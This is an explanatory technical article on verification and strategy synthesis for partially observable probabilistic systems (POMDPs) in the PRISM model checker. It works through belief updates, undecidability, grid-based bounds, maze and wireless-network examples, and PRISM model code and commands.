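# David Parker's Work on Verifying and Controlling Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems

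## What changes when the state is hidden

David Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, leads the development of PRISM, a program that checks mathematical models of systems with random behaviour. With Gethin Norman of the University of Glasgow and Xueyi Zou, then at the University of York, he extended PRISM to systems in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) covers systems that run in real time. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017) adds a full treatment of models that move in discrete steps. An engineer can use the method to prove a limit on what any attacker can achieve with the information it has, or to construct a strategy for a robot that must rely on its sensors alone.

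Parker's work belongs to probabilistic model checking, in which an engineer describes a system as a set of states with random moves between them, writes the requirement as a formula, and has a program calculate whether the model meets it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. It names autonomous systems with unreliable sensors and security protocols with secret keys as the cases where partly hidden state matters.

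### The models

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions. Some of the actions are available in each state. Taking action a in state s moves the system to state s′ with probability P(s, a)(s′). States and actions can also carry rewards, which are non-negative numbers that add up as the system runs. Despite the name, they often measure quantities to keep low, such as moves made, energy used or packets lost.

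A strategy chooses the actions that the MDP leaves open. It maps each history of states and actions to the next action, or to a random choice among actions.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations and assigns one to each state. A strategy can now use only past observations and actions, so it must make the same choice after any two histories with the same observations and actions. States with the same observation must also have the same available actions, because otherwise a strategy could use the available actions to tell them apart.

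Other definitions let the observation depend on the last action or on chance, as with a noisy sensor. Any such model can be converted to an equivalent one in the simpler form, with only a polynomial increase in the number of states.

The two most important quantities are the reachability probability and the expected reward. The reachability probability is the chance that the system ever enters a set of target states. The expected reward is the average total reward accumulated until it does, and is infinite if there is any chance that it never will. Both depend on the strategy, so the usual goal is to find the minimum or maximum over all strategies.

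### Verification and strategy synthesis

Verification means showing that a property holds under every possible strategy, which suits cases where an attacker or an unpredictable environment makes the choices. When the designer controls the choices, as with a robot or a network device, strategy synthesis is more suitable because it finds one strategy under which the property holds.

Verification and control use the same calculation. The property "the system reaches the target with probability at least 0.9" holds under every strategy exactly when the minimum probability of reaching the target is at least 0.9. A strategy that keeps the probability below 0.9 exists exactly when that minimum is below 0.9, and any such strategy is a counterexample to the property. Checking a security requirement such as "no attacker succeeds with probability above 0.1" requires computing the maximum probability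 instead.

Hiding the state shrinks the set of strategies over which the maximum and minimum are taken, so the maximum cannot rise and the minimum cannot fall. An engineer who treats the system as an ordinary MDP may therefore get a maximum that is too high or a minimum that is too low. The consequences of this error differ between the two problems.

Verifying a partially observable system as an MDP, which treats the state as visible, can raise false alarms. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which a player who can see the secret code has a trivial winning strategy. An MDP model of a security protocol gives the attacker the same advantage, so a secure protocol can fail verification. A protocol that passes is also secure against an attacker who sees less, but a failure doesn't show that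 the protocol is insecure.

Synthesis that wrongly assumes the state is visible can produce strategies that a real controller cannot follow. For example, the best way to send packets over several wireless channels may be to check which channels are working and use one of those, but a device that cannot tell which channels are working cannot do this.

Hiding the state can greatly reduce the best achievable probability of reaching a target. In an example from the 2015 paper, a random choice sends the system to one of two locations that look the same. To reach the target, the system must leave one location immediately and the other after one unit of time. If the location is visible, a strategy can always succeed. If it is hidden, the strategy must use the same waiting time for both locations, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.5.

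### A maze worked by hand

Norman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty hidden state causes with a maze that R. McCallum introduced in 1993. It has 11 locations, with a corridor along the top and three passages running south from it. The target is location 10, at the bottom of the middle passage.

```
0   1   2   3   4
5       6       7
8      10       9
```

A robot starts in one of the other ten locations, each equally likely. It can try to move north, east, south or west, and if it hits a wall it stays put. It can see only which sides of its current location have walls, so locations 5, 6 and 7 look the same, as do 1 and 3, and 8 and 9. The aim is to reach the target in as few moves as possible on average.

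| Start | Walls seen | Moves if the location is visible | Moves if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, west | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | north, south | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | north | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | north, south | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | north, east | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | east, west | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | east, west | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | east, west | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | east, south, west | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | east, south, west | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 39 | 43 |

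With the location visible, the robot takes the shortest route every time, and the average is 39/10 = 3.9 moves.

With the location hidden, the robot loses time in two places. Suppose it first sees walls to the east and west. It may be in 5, 6 or 7. Going north is right for 5 and 7, and it also reveals the location, because 0, 2 and 4 all look different. If the robot started in 6, though, the target was one move south, so going north first adds two moves. Going south first would be worse, because it would avoid that detour from 6 but add two moves from 5 and two from 7.

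The robot also loses moves when it sees walls to the north and south, because it could be in location 1 or 3 and has to guess which. The table's figures are for going east, which is right from 1 but adds two moves from 3. Going west would instead add two moves from 1. Locations 8 and 9 also look alike, but the robot should go north from either, so the ambiguity there adds no moves. The total rises by four, and the average becomes 4.3.

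The maze also shows why a strategy may need memory. When the robot first sees walls to the east and west, it should go north. Once it has passed through location 2 and turned south, it sees walls on the same two sides at location 6, but now it should keep going south. If it always went north on seeing these walls, it would move back and forth between 2 and 6 forever. If it always went south, a robot that started in 5 would be stuck moving between 5 and 8. In an ordinary MDP, memory isn't needed to optimise reachability probabilities or expected rewards, because there is always an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state.

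In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) describe a starker case. A robot on a six-square grid must reach a goal without entering a hazard, and two of the squares look identical to it. If it always goes south from those two squares, or always east, it has no chance of success. It has some chance if it tries to go east twice and then goes south, because each attempt to go east makes it more likely to be in the square where south is the right move.

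### Beliefs

A full history grows without limit, but a strategy needs only the belief, which is the probability distribution over states given everything observed so far. After the robot first sees walls to the east and west, its belief assigns probability 1/3 to each of locations 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose the current belief is b, the strategy takes action a, and the next observation is o. The new belief b′ follows from Bayes' rule. For each state s′ whose observation is o:

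```
             sum over s of  b(s) · P(s, a)(s′)
b′(s′)  =  -------------------------------------
             sum over s of  b(s) · P(s, a)(o)
```

Here P(s, a)(o) is the total probability of moving from s to any state with observation o. States with a different observation get probability zero. The numerator is the probability of reaching s′, and the denominator is the probability of seeing o.

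In an example from Bork and colleagues, a system is known to be in state s0. Action a leaves it there with probability 1/5, moves it to s1 with probability 3/5, and moves it to s2 with probability 1/5. States s1 and s2 produce the same observation, and s0 produces a different one. If the next observation is the one s1 and s2 share, dividing their probabilities by their sum, 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, gives a new belief of 3/4 for s1 and 1/4 for s2. Taking action a again leads to state s3 with certainty from s1 and with probability 3/4 from s2, so the chance of reaching s3 is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3/4 = 15/16.

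The belief MDP treats each belief as a state. After action a in belief b, the model moves to the updated belief for observation o with the probability of seeing o. The reward for an action is its average reward over the states in the belief, weighted by their probabilities. A belief is in the target if every state still possible under it has a target observation. The controller can always compute the current belief, so the belief MDP has no hidden state.

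The belief MDP has the same optimal probabilities and expected rewards as the POMDP, so a strategy can base its choice on the current belief alone instead of remembering the history. But even a POMDP with two states that look the same has a continuum of possible beliefs, one for every way of dividing the probability between them. Only finitely many beliefs can follow from any one belief and action, but infinitely many may be reachable over an unlimited run, so the standard algorithms for finite MDPs no longer apply directly.

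### Why no algorithm finds the optimum in general

For an ordinary MDP, a computer can find the maximum reachability probability in time polynomial in the size of the model. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute this probability for every POMDP. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write that the result also rules out an algorithm that always approximates the probability to within 1/3.

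The difficulty arises even when nothing can be observed. If every state looks the same, a strategy amounts to a list of actions fixed in advance. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short proof for this case, using a model with two actions, "check" and "sim".

From the start state, "check" moves the system to the left or right state with equal probability. Each "sim" then leaves the system where it is with probability x if it is in the left state, or 1 − x if it is in the right state, and otherwise returns it to the start state. A second "check" ends the round. The system then succeeds permanently if it was in the left state, fails permanently if it was in the right state, and begins another round if it was in the start state.

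Let x be 2/3. After one "check" and five "sims", the system is most likely back at the start. If it is not, the odds are 32 to 1 that it is on the left. Repeating such rounds many times brings the chance of success close to 32/33. With ten "sims" per round, it approaches 1024/1025. Longer lists can bring the chance arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it, because the first round can always fail. If x is 1/2 or less, no list does better than 1/2. The optimum therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 as x rises above 1/2.

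The proof uses this jump. Fijalkow replaces the fixed number x with the probability that a second blind model accepts a sequence of actions chosen by the strategy. The optimum is now 1 if some sequence has an acceptance probability above 1/2, and at most 1/2 if none does. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a sequence exists, because it could then be used to solve Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve. In that problem, we are given pairs of strings and must decide whether some sequence of pairs spells out the same text from the first strings as from the second. An algorithm that estimated the optimum with an error of less than 1/4 could tell whether such a sequence of actions exists, so no algorithm can do that either.

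The problem remains for POMDPs in general, since the blind models are themselves POMDPs. The theorem does not rule out solving particular models, such as the maze, or some restricted classes. It also allows for a method that returns lower and upper bounds on the optimum without guaranteeing how close they will be. Norman, Parker and Zou developed such a method, using a finite grid of beliefs.

### Discounted and undiscounted goals

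POMDPs were a standard tool of AI planning, with practical algorithms, long before verification researchers took them up. Most of those algorithms solve a different problem from verification. Some look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Others discount future rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by λ^t for some number λ below 1. Rewards far in the future then contribute almost nothing, so an algorithm can ignore them and still approximate the optimum to any precision, given enough time.

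Verification usually means checking whether something ever happens. In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) describe maximising a reachability probability as a core problem of model checking and as naturally undiscounted. Without discounting, a leaked key counts the same whether a protocol leaks it on the first message or the thousandth.

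Discounting makes late failures look unlikely. Suppose a system is certain to fail at step 500. With λ = 0.99, its discounted failure probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so it would pass a requirement that the probability of failure stay below 1%. Raising λ to 0.9999 increases the result to about 0.95, but a system certain to fail at step 50,000 would again get about 0.007.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) partially answers this objection. It proves that, for any chosen tolerance, a discount factor close enough to 1 keeps the error below that tolerance when the goal is to avoid bad states. But how close the factor must be depends on the model, and no discounted reward represents such a goal exactly.

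The weakness matters less in synthesis than in verification. A strategy found by discounting may be good, and an engineer can check it by calculating its undiscounted probability of success. Verification requires proof that an attacker has no better strategy, and Bork and colleagues point out that discounted and fixed-horizon methods cannot provide it.

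## Computing bounds and a strategy from beliefs

Norman and colleagues' method computes two bounds, one on each side of the optimal value. The first, derived from values stored for a finite grid of beliefs, is a limit that no strategy can beat. The second is the value that one particular strategy attains. If the bounds are inconclusive, the program increases the grid resolution and repeats the calculation.

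### Reducing the property to reachability

An engineer may want to know the chance of reaching a target while avoiding certain states, the chance of reaching it within k steps, or the reward collected over the first k steps. The program first modifies the model so that each of these becomes either the chance of reaching a target or the reward accumulated on the way there.

It can exclude unsafe states by turning them into dead ends. It can also impose a time limit by adding a step counter to the state, but this makes the model larger. A robot model on a 3×3 grid, described below, has 18 states when the limit is one move and 45 when it is four.

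The rest of this section mostly describes the maximum probability of reaching a target. The other cases work in nearly the same way.

### Value iteration on a grid of beliefs

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an ordinary MDP. It gives target states the value 1 and all others 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's value to the average value of the states that may come next, under the action that makes this average highest. After n rounds, a state's value is the best chance of reaching the target within n steps.

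The belief MDP has infinitely many states, so the program stores values only for beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/M, where M is the grid resolution. Lovejoy proposed this uniform grid in 1991.

An action taken in a grid belief often leads to a belief that is not on the grid. The program estimates the new belief's value by interpolation, writing the belief as a weighted average of nearby grid beliefs and averaging their values with the same weights. Suppose M is 2 and the new belief gives probability 1/3 to each of three states, like the robot's belief in the maze when it first sees walls to the east and west. This belief is the average of the grid beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), so its estimated value is the average of their values.

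The update for a grid belief g is:

```
V(g)  ←  max over a of   sum over o of  P(g, a)(o) · [ λ1·V(g1) + ... + λn·V(gn) ]
```

Here P(g, a)(o) is the probability of observing o after taking action a in belief g. The beliefs g1 to gn are the grid neighbours of the updated belief, and λ1 to λn are their weights. For expected rewards, the program adds the reward for the action.

The weights don't depend on the values, so they can serve as probabilities. Bork and colleagues show that the calculation amounts to solving a finite MDP whose states are the grid beliefs. When the true belief would fall between grid points, this MDP moves to one of the neighbours at random, using the weights as probabilities.

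Lovejoy's method was for discounted rewards. Yu and Bertsekas extended it to long-run average costs in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (2004), and Yu extended it to undiscounted total costs in *Approximate solution methods for partially observable Markov and semi-Markov decision processes* (2006). Norman and colleagues built on this work because it needs neither discounting nor a limit on the number of steps.

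### Why interpolation errs in a known direction

Suppose a strategy succeeds with probability 0.9 from one state and 0.3 from another. If the first state has probability b, the strategy succeeds with probability 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b). For any fixed strategy, the success probability is a straight line when plotted against b.

The maximum value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so the maximum is a convex function of the belief. A straight segment between two points on a convex curve never passes below the curve, so interpolating along such segments can overestimate the maximum but never underestimate it. Later rounds of value iteration build on these estimates, but any error is still an overestimate, so the final result is an upper bound. The minimum is the height of the lowest line, so it is concave and interpolation gives a lower bound.

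Yu and Bertsekas also explain the bound by considering a controller that receives a hint after each step about which of the neighbouring grid beliefs to adopt. The extra information cannot reduce its best chance of success, so that chance is an upper bound for a controller without hints. When M is 1, each grid belief is a single state, so the hints reveal the state completely and the bound is the same as for an ordinary MDP.

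A small example shows how the bound depends on M. A system is in one of two hidden states, and a player has one guess at which. If the first state has probability b, the best guess is right with probability max(b, 1 − b). Here the states are equally likely, so b = 1/2 and this probability is 0.5.

| M | Grid values of b | Interpolated value at b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0.5 |
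| 3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 2/3 |

With M = 2, the belief is on the grid and the bound is exact. With M = 3, the belief lies halfway between the grid points 1/3 and 2/3. The best guess is right with probability 2/3 at both points, so the interpolated value is also 2/3. A finer grid can therefore give a worse bound. In this example, the bound is exact for every even M and equals 1/2 + 1/(2M) for every odd M, so the error still shrinks to zero as M grows.

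### Extracting a strategy and deciding the question

To build a strategy, the program starts from the initial belief and chooses an action that is best according to the grid values. It then calculates the belief that would follow each possible observation, chooses an action for each of those beliefs, and so on. It doesn't round these beliefs to the grid. If it reaches a belief again, it reuses the action it chose earlier.

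The strategy only needs to store which of these beliefs is current, so its memory is finite if the list of beliefs is finite. Bork and colleagues later found that only finitely many beliefs can arise in each of the POMDPs they took from the 2017 paper.

Once the strategy has fixed every choice, only the random moves remain, and the model becomes a Markov chain. The program solves this chain, without interpolation, to find the strategy's probability of success. The best strategy must do at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on the maximum. In the guessing example, any strategy succeeds with probability 0.5, so the lower bound is always 0.5. The upper bound is 1 for M = 1, 0.5 for M = 2, and 2/3 for M = 3.

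The program can now compare the bounds with the threshold p in the requirement. It uses bounds on the minimum for "at least p" and bounds on the maximum for "at most p".

| Position of p | "At least p under every strategy" | "At most p under every strategy" |
|---|---|---|
| Below both bounds | True | False |
| Between the bounds | Undecided | Undecided |
| Above both bounds | False | True |

An "at least" requirement also holds if p equals the lower bound, and an "at most" requirement if p equals the upper bound. Every "true" in the table relies on the bound from the grid, because only that bound covers all strategies. Every "false" relies on the bound from the synthesised strategy, which is the counterexample.

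Suppose the requirement is that no player guesses correctly with probability above 0.6. The grid with M = 2 is enough to prove this, but the grid with M = 3 leaves it undecided because 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 2/3.

Strategy synthesis uses the same comparison. Suppose an engineer wants a strategy that keeps the probability of failure below p. If the synthesised strategy's failure probability is below p, it meets the requirement. If the bound from the grid is p or more, no strategy can meet it. Otherwise the program raises M and tries again.

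### How quickly the grid grows

A grid belief divides M equal units of probability among the states that share an observation. If there are n such states, the number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient

```
( M + n − 1 )
(   n − 1   )
```

Norman and colleagues' robot example shows how fast this number rises. A robot starts at a random place on a square grid and must reach the south-east corner in as few moves as possible on average. It can tell when it has reached the target, but all the other squares look the same. If it tries to move off the grid, it stays where it is.

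| Robot's grid | M | Grid beliefs | Bound from the grid | Bound from the strategy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 | 331 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 0.1 |
| 3×3 | 8 | 6,436 | 2.84 | 2.88 | 1.0 |
| 4×4 | 4 | 3,061 | 3.27 | 4.13 | 0.8 |
| 4×4 | 8 | 319,771 | 3.91 | 4.13 | 60.6 |

On the 3×3 grid, eight squares look alike. With M = 4, the formula gives 330 beliefs, and one further belief brings the total to 331. Doubling M to 8 multiplies the total by about 19. On the 4×4 grid, where 15 squares look alike, the same change multiplies the total by about 104.

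The strategy for the 3×3 grid is already optimal at M = 4, although the bounds don't yet prove it. Since the robot sees nothing useful before it reaches the target, a strategy is in effect a fixed list of moves. One good list is east, south, south, east. After the first move, the robot has yet to reach the target from seven of the eight possible starts. That number falls to five after the second move, three after the third and zero after the fourth. The moves over all starts total 8 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 23, so the average is 23/8 = 2.875.

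The average for any fixed list is a whole number divided by eight, so the next value better than 2.875 would be 22/8 = 2.75. The grid bound of 2.63 at M = 4 doesn't exclude 2.75, but the bound of 2.84 at M = 8 does. This proves that 2.875 is optimal, even though the lower and upper bounds still differ slightly.

### A strategy that never reaches the target

A coarse grid can also lead to a bad strategy. Norman and colleagues enlarge the maze by adding a location at the south end of each of the three passages, and move the target to the new middle location. With M = 2, the synthesised strategy has some chance of never reaching the target, so its expected number of moves is infinite and the calculation gives no useful upper bound.

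Interpolation can cause this kind of failure. In the enlarged maze, six locations have walls only to the east and west, but a grid belief with M = 2 can include at most two of them. The grid values are therefore calculated as if the robot will soon narrow down its location, even if its next move reveals nothing. A strategy based on these values can keep repeating such moves. With M = 3, the strategy reaches the target.

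The other results printed for this maze are unreliable. The paper gives the optimum as 5.3077 moves, but this doesn't match the strategy it describes, which goes north from any location with walls only to the east and west until the robot knows where it is. The moves needed under that strategy are:

| Starting locations | Number of starts | Total moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends of the top corridor | 2 | 10 |
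| Middle of the corridor | 1 | 3 |
| Between the middle and the ends | 2 | 10 |
| Walls only to the east and west | 6 | 35 |
| Dead ends of the outer passages | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 13 | 74 |

The average is 74/13, or about 5.69. Bork and colleagues later obtained 5.69 for this maze, both with PRISM and with their own program.

### What a finer grid guarantees

Both bounds are valid for every M, but nobody can say in advance how large M must be to bring them within a given distance of each other. It is also unclear whether they eventually meet as M grows.

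For discounted costs, Yu and Bertsekas proved that the bound from the grid and the cost of the resulting strategy both converge to the optimum as the grid spacing shrinks to zero.

For undiscounted properties, Norman and colleagues cite a convergence result from Yu's thesis that requires non-negative rewards and a finite total reward. They apply it to reachability probabilities by giving a single reward of 1 when the system reaches the target. For expected rewards, they first remove the states from which the system cannot reach the target with probability 1.

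This guarantee holds for minimum probabilities. The minimum probability of reaching the target within n steps rises towards the overall minimum as n grows, and a fine enough grid can approximate it closely for any fixed n. The grid bound for unlimited time is at least as high as the n-step bound, so it must approach the true minimum from below as the grid becomes finer.

For maximum probabilities, the bounds cannot converge in every model. Fijalkow and colleagues write that the bounds from PRISM and similar tools have no general guarantee of converging, which follows from undecidability. A program could list more and more finite plans to obtain lower bounds that approach the maximum. If the upper bound from the grid always approached it too, the program could stop when the two were close and so approximate the maximum in every model, which no algorithm can do.

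The model with the actions "check" and "sim", used earlier to explain undecidability, shows what can go wrong. Suppose x is 1/2 and the controller can see when it has succeeded or failed. A second "check" succeeds from the left state but fails from the right one. Each "sim" may send the system back to the start, but the two states always remain equally likely, so no strategy succeeds with probability above 1/2.

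After enough "sims", the probabilities of left and right become too small for the grid to represent. Interpolation then replaces the belief with neighbouring grid beliefs, some of which rule out the left state and some the right. A controller with this hint can wait until the right state is ruled out before using the second "check". It never fails, and it can start as many rounds as it needs, so it eventually succeeds. The grid's bound is therefore 1 for every M, while the true maximum is 1/2.

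A bound that stops improving as the resolution M rises may therefore still be far from the optimum. Because the bound is valid, an engineer who relies on it will never accept an insecure protocol, but may be unable to prove that a secure protocol is secure, however high the resolution.

### Models with stronger guarantees

Several classes of POMDP avoid this problem. The simplest are deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state and action determine both the next state and the observation, so the only uncertainty is about the starting state. Only finitely many beliefs can arise, so solving a finite MDP gives the exact optimum, although that MDP may be exponentially large. The mazes and the robot grids belong to this class if the random starting position is treated as the initial belief.

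Fijalkow and colleagues define a broader class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs. In these models the next state may be random, but the current state, the action and the next observation together determine it. Once a controller can identify the current state, it can therefore identify every later one, and the number of states consistent with its history can never increase.

One example is the tiger problem, a standard test in AI planning. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for it any number of times before opening one. The agent sometimes hears the tiger behind the wrong door, so infinitely many beliefs are possible, but the tiger never moves. A protocol with a secret chosen once at the start also qualifies if everything else is visible, but a wireless network whose channels switch on and off unseen does not, because its hidden state changes.

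For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the maximum reachability probability to any chosen precision. It explores the possible beliefs as a tree and maintains a lower and an upper bound, as other methods do, but it differs in how it handles parts of the model where the system can remain indefinitely. In some of these, the controller can distinguish the hidden possibilities with any desired reliability by staying long enough. In the others, only finitely many beliefs can arise. Treating the two cases differently ensures that the bounds converge. The algorithm's running time is triply exponential in the worst case, and whether a much faster algorithm exists is an open question.

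Revealing POMDPs allow hidden changes but limit how long the controller can remain uncertain. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines two forms. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the controller is certain to learn the exact state infinitely often, whatever strategy it follows. A system that keeps resetting, with each reset visible, has this property. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every move has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

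Belly and colleagues ask whether some strategy can meet a requirement with probability 1. The requirement may concern behaviour over an infinite run, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Their algorithm tracks which states are possible but ignores how likely each is, so it has only finitely many cases to check. Ignoring these probabilities can give wrong answers in general, but the answers are exact for all such requirements in strongly revealing models and for some of them in weakly revealing ones.

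Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, extend the results for strongly revealing models from certainty to probabilities. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching a target, or of meeting one of these long-run requirements, to any chosen precision in exponential time. They also prove that an optimal strategy always exists for the long-run requirements, so if strategies can bring the probability of meeting one arbitrarily close to 1, some strategy meets it with probability exactly 1. This can fail when nothing is revealed, as in the "check" and "sim" model with x = 2/3.

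An engineer should check for the revealing property before converting a model to the form PRISM uses, in which each state has one fixed observation. A strongly revealing POMDP written directly in that form is an ordinary MDP, because a state that can sometimes be identified from its observation can then always be identified.

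## Writing and running a model in PRISM, with and without clocks

An engineer gives PRISM a text file that describes the system and a formula that specifies the probability or expected reward to compute. For its first two decades, PRISM officially accepted only models whose whole state is visible. Zou (2014), in *A Prototypical PRISM Extension for POMDPs*, proposed a first extension to handle hidden state as a Google Summer of Code project. Norman, Parker and Zou used a prototype for their 2015 and 2017 papers. Parker (2021), in *PRISM 4.7*, announced the first official release to support POMDPs and their real-time counterparts.

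### A wireless network as a PRISM model

In one of Norman and colleagues' case studies, a transmitter sends packets to several users, each over a separate wireless channel. Time is divided into periods, each with the same number of slots. Every user has a new packet at the start of a period, and the transmitter can try to send one packet per slot. It drops any packet it hasn't delivered by the end of the period.

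Each channel is either up or down, and its status can change at random between slots. Only the channels' status is hidden, because checking it would use up network capacity. The version below is cut down to two users and one period.

```
pomdp

observables t, turn, wait1, wait2 endobservables

const int T;                          // number of slots
const double p1 = 0.8;                // channel 1 stays up
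const double r1 = 0.2;                // channel 1 comes back up
const double p2 = 0.6;
const double r2 = 0.4;

module transmitter
  t    : [0..T] init 0;               // slots started so far
  turn : [0..1] init 0;               // 1 when a choice is due

  [slot]  turn=0 & t<T -> (turn'=1) & (t'=t+1);
  [idle]  turn=1 -> (turn'=0);
  [send1] turn=1 -> (turn'=0);
  [send2] turn=1 -> (turn'=0);
  []      turn=0 & t=T -> true;
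endmodule

module packet1
  wait1 : [0..1] init 1;              // 0 once delivered
  [send1] wait1=1 & up1=1 -> (wait1'=0);
  [send1] wait1=1 & up1=0 -> true;
endmodule

module channel1
  up1 : [0..1] init 0;                // 1 when the channel is up
  [slot] t=0         -> 0.5 : (up1'=0) + 0.5 : (up1'=1);
  [slot] t>0 & up1=0 -> 1-r1 : (up1'=0) + r1 : (up1'=1);
  [slot] t>0 & up1=1 -> 1-p1 : (up1'=0) + p1 : (up1'=1);
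endmodule

module packet2 = packet1 [wait1=wait2, up1=up2, send1=send2] endmodule
module channel2 = channel1 [up1=up2, p1=p2, r1=r2] endmodule

rewards "dropped"
  [idle]  t=T : wait1 + wait2;
  [send1] t=T : wait1 + wait2 - up1;
  [send2] t=T : wait1 + wait2 - up2;
endrewards
```

A module is one component of the system, with its own variables. Each line that contains an arrow is a guarded command. The name in square brackets is the action, and the condition before the arrow is the guard, which must hold for the command to apply. The possible updates and their probabilities follow the arrow, and a prime marks a variable's new value. A strategy chooses the action when several are available, which happens here when `turn` is 1.

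Modules that share an action carry it out together, so each `slot` action advances the transmitter's counter and updates both channels. A module can also block a shared action. For example, `packet1` blocks `send1` once its packet has arrived. The last two modules are copies of earlier ones with the names changed.

The action `send1` needs a command for each status of the channel. Without the second, `send1` would be available only when the channel was up, which isn't allowed in a POMDP because the status is hidden.

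The `rewards` block counts undelivered packets at the last choice. If the transmitter uses that choice to send packet 1 and channel 1 is up, the packet arrives, so the formula subtracts `up1`. Rewards can depend on hidden variables such as `up1` because the strategy never observes the rewards.

The full model has several periods and gives each packet a random priority. Delivering a packet earns 1, 10 or 20 points depending on its priority. For c users, the model needs 3c + 1 modules, with one each for every user's packet, priority and channel, and one for the transmitter. The published code starts its slot counter differently, so its last period is one slot short.

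A modeller can answer design questions by making small edits to a model. Norman and colleagues wanted to know whether leaving a slot unused is ever worthwhile while packets are waiting. They changed the guard on `idle` so that the action was available only after every packet had arrived, and compared the results. They found that idling helps slightly, but only when packets have priorities.

### Queries

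Two commands ask for the best chance of delivering both packets and the lowest expected number dropped:

```
prism wireless.prism -const T=2 -pf 'Pmax=? [ F (wait1=0 & wait2=0) ]'
prism wireless.prism -const T=2 -pf 'R{"dropped"}min=? [ F (turn=0 & t=T) ]'
```

`F` means "eventually", and `-const` sets any constant that the file leaves undefined. Given a range such as `T=2:6`, PRISM repeats the calculation for each value.

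This model is small enough to solve by hand. With two slots, the best strategy tries each channel once. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so both packets arrive with probability 0.25, and the transmitter drops one packet on average. Trying the same channel again after a failure would be worse, because a channel that was down has only a 0.2 or 0.4 probability of being up in the next slot.

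The `observables` line lists variables that the strategy can observe exactly. For partial information about a variable, PRISM's *Partially Observable Models* gives a second form, which defines an observable by an expression. Suppose the transmitter has a sensor that detects whether at least one channel is up:

```
observable "carrier" = (up1 + up2 > 0);
```

Both forms can appear in the same file, and queries can refer to `"carrier"` by name. To make the whole state visible, an engineer can change `pomdp` to `mdp` and delete the observables. The expected number of dropped packets with T = 2 is then:

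| What the strategy observes about the channels | Packets dropped |
|---|---|
| Nothing directly | 1.00 |
| Whether at least one is up | 0.95 |
| The status of each | 0.77 |

The sensor helps because a failed attempt now reveals more. If the sensor shows a carrier and channel 2 then fails, channel 1 must be up, and it will still be up in the next slot with probability 0.8. The sensor shows a carrier with probability 3/4. If it does, channel 2 works with probability 2/3, and after a success channel 1 works with probability 1/2. If there is no carrier, the best plan is to wait and try channel 2, which succeeds with probability 0.4. The expected number of deliveries is 3/4 · (2/3 · 1.5 + 1/3 · 0.8) + 1/4 · 0.4 = 1.05.

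PRISM accepts fewer kinds of query for POMDPs than for ordinary MDPs. The property section of the manual, also titled *Partially Observable Models*, lists three. The first two are the probability of reaching a target and the expected reward accumulated on the way, as in the two commands above. The third is the probability of reaching the target with `remain` holding at every step before that, as in `Pmax=? [ remain U target ]`, where `U` stands for "until". All three can ask for a minimum or a maximum. An engineer can also replace `min=?` or `max=?` with a threshold, as in `P<=0.3 [ F target ]`, to check whether the limit holds under every strategy. Since version 4.7, PRISM has reported an error if its results are too inaccurate to settle such a comparison.

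The target must be observable, so if one state satisfies it, every state that looks the same must satisfy it too. The query `F up1=1` breaks this rule, and declaring `up1=1` as a named observable fixes the problem. The extra information doesn't change the optimal value for that query, because a strategy without it can act as if it had not yet reached the target. If it has already reached the target, its later actions can't affect whether it succeeded.

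PRISM also computes values from only one state, so a model with a random starting point needs a first step that makes the random choice, as `slot` does here when `t` is 0.

The logic in Norman and colleagues' 2017 paper also has properties for the probability of reaching a target within k steps, the reward at step k, and the total reward over the first k steps. In the current release, an engineer can instead add a step counter to the model, much as `t` counts slots.

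### Exporting strategies and models

PRISM's pages on settings don't cover the grid resolution M. The switch is `-gridresolution`, followed by a number, and `prism -help` prints the full list of switches. The switch `-exportstrat` saves the strategy:

```
prism wireless.prism -const T=2 -pf 'Pmax=? [ F (wait1=0 & wait2=0) ]'
      -gridresolution 20 -exportstrat strategy.dot
```

In *PRISM 4.8*, Parker (2023) announced strategy generation for POMDPs. The file extension determines how the strategy is written: `.dot` gives a diagram, `.tra` gives a list of the transitions that remain possible under the strategy, and other extensions give a list of actions. The diagram and the transition list are the most useful formats for strategies with memory, because they show how the memory changes. The option `mode=reduce` removes the choices, leaving a Markov chain that PRISM can load and analyse again.

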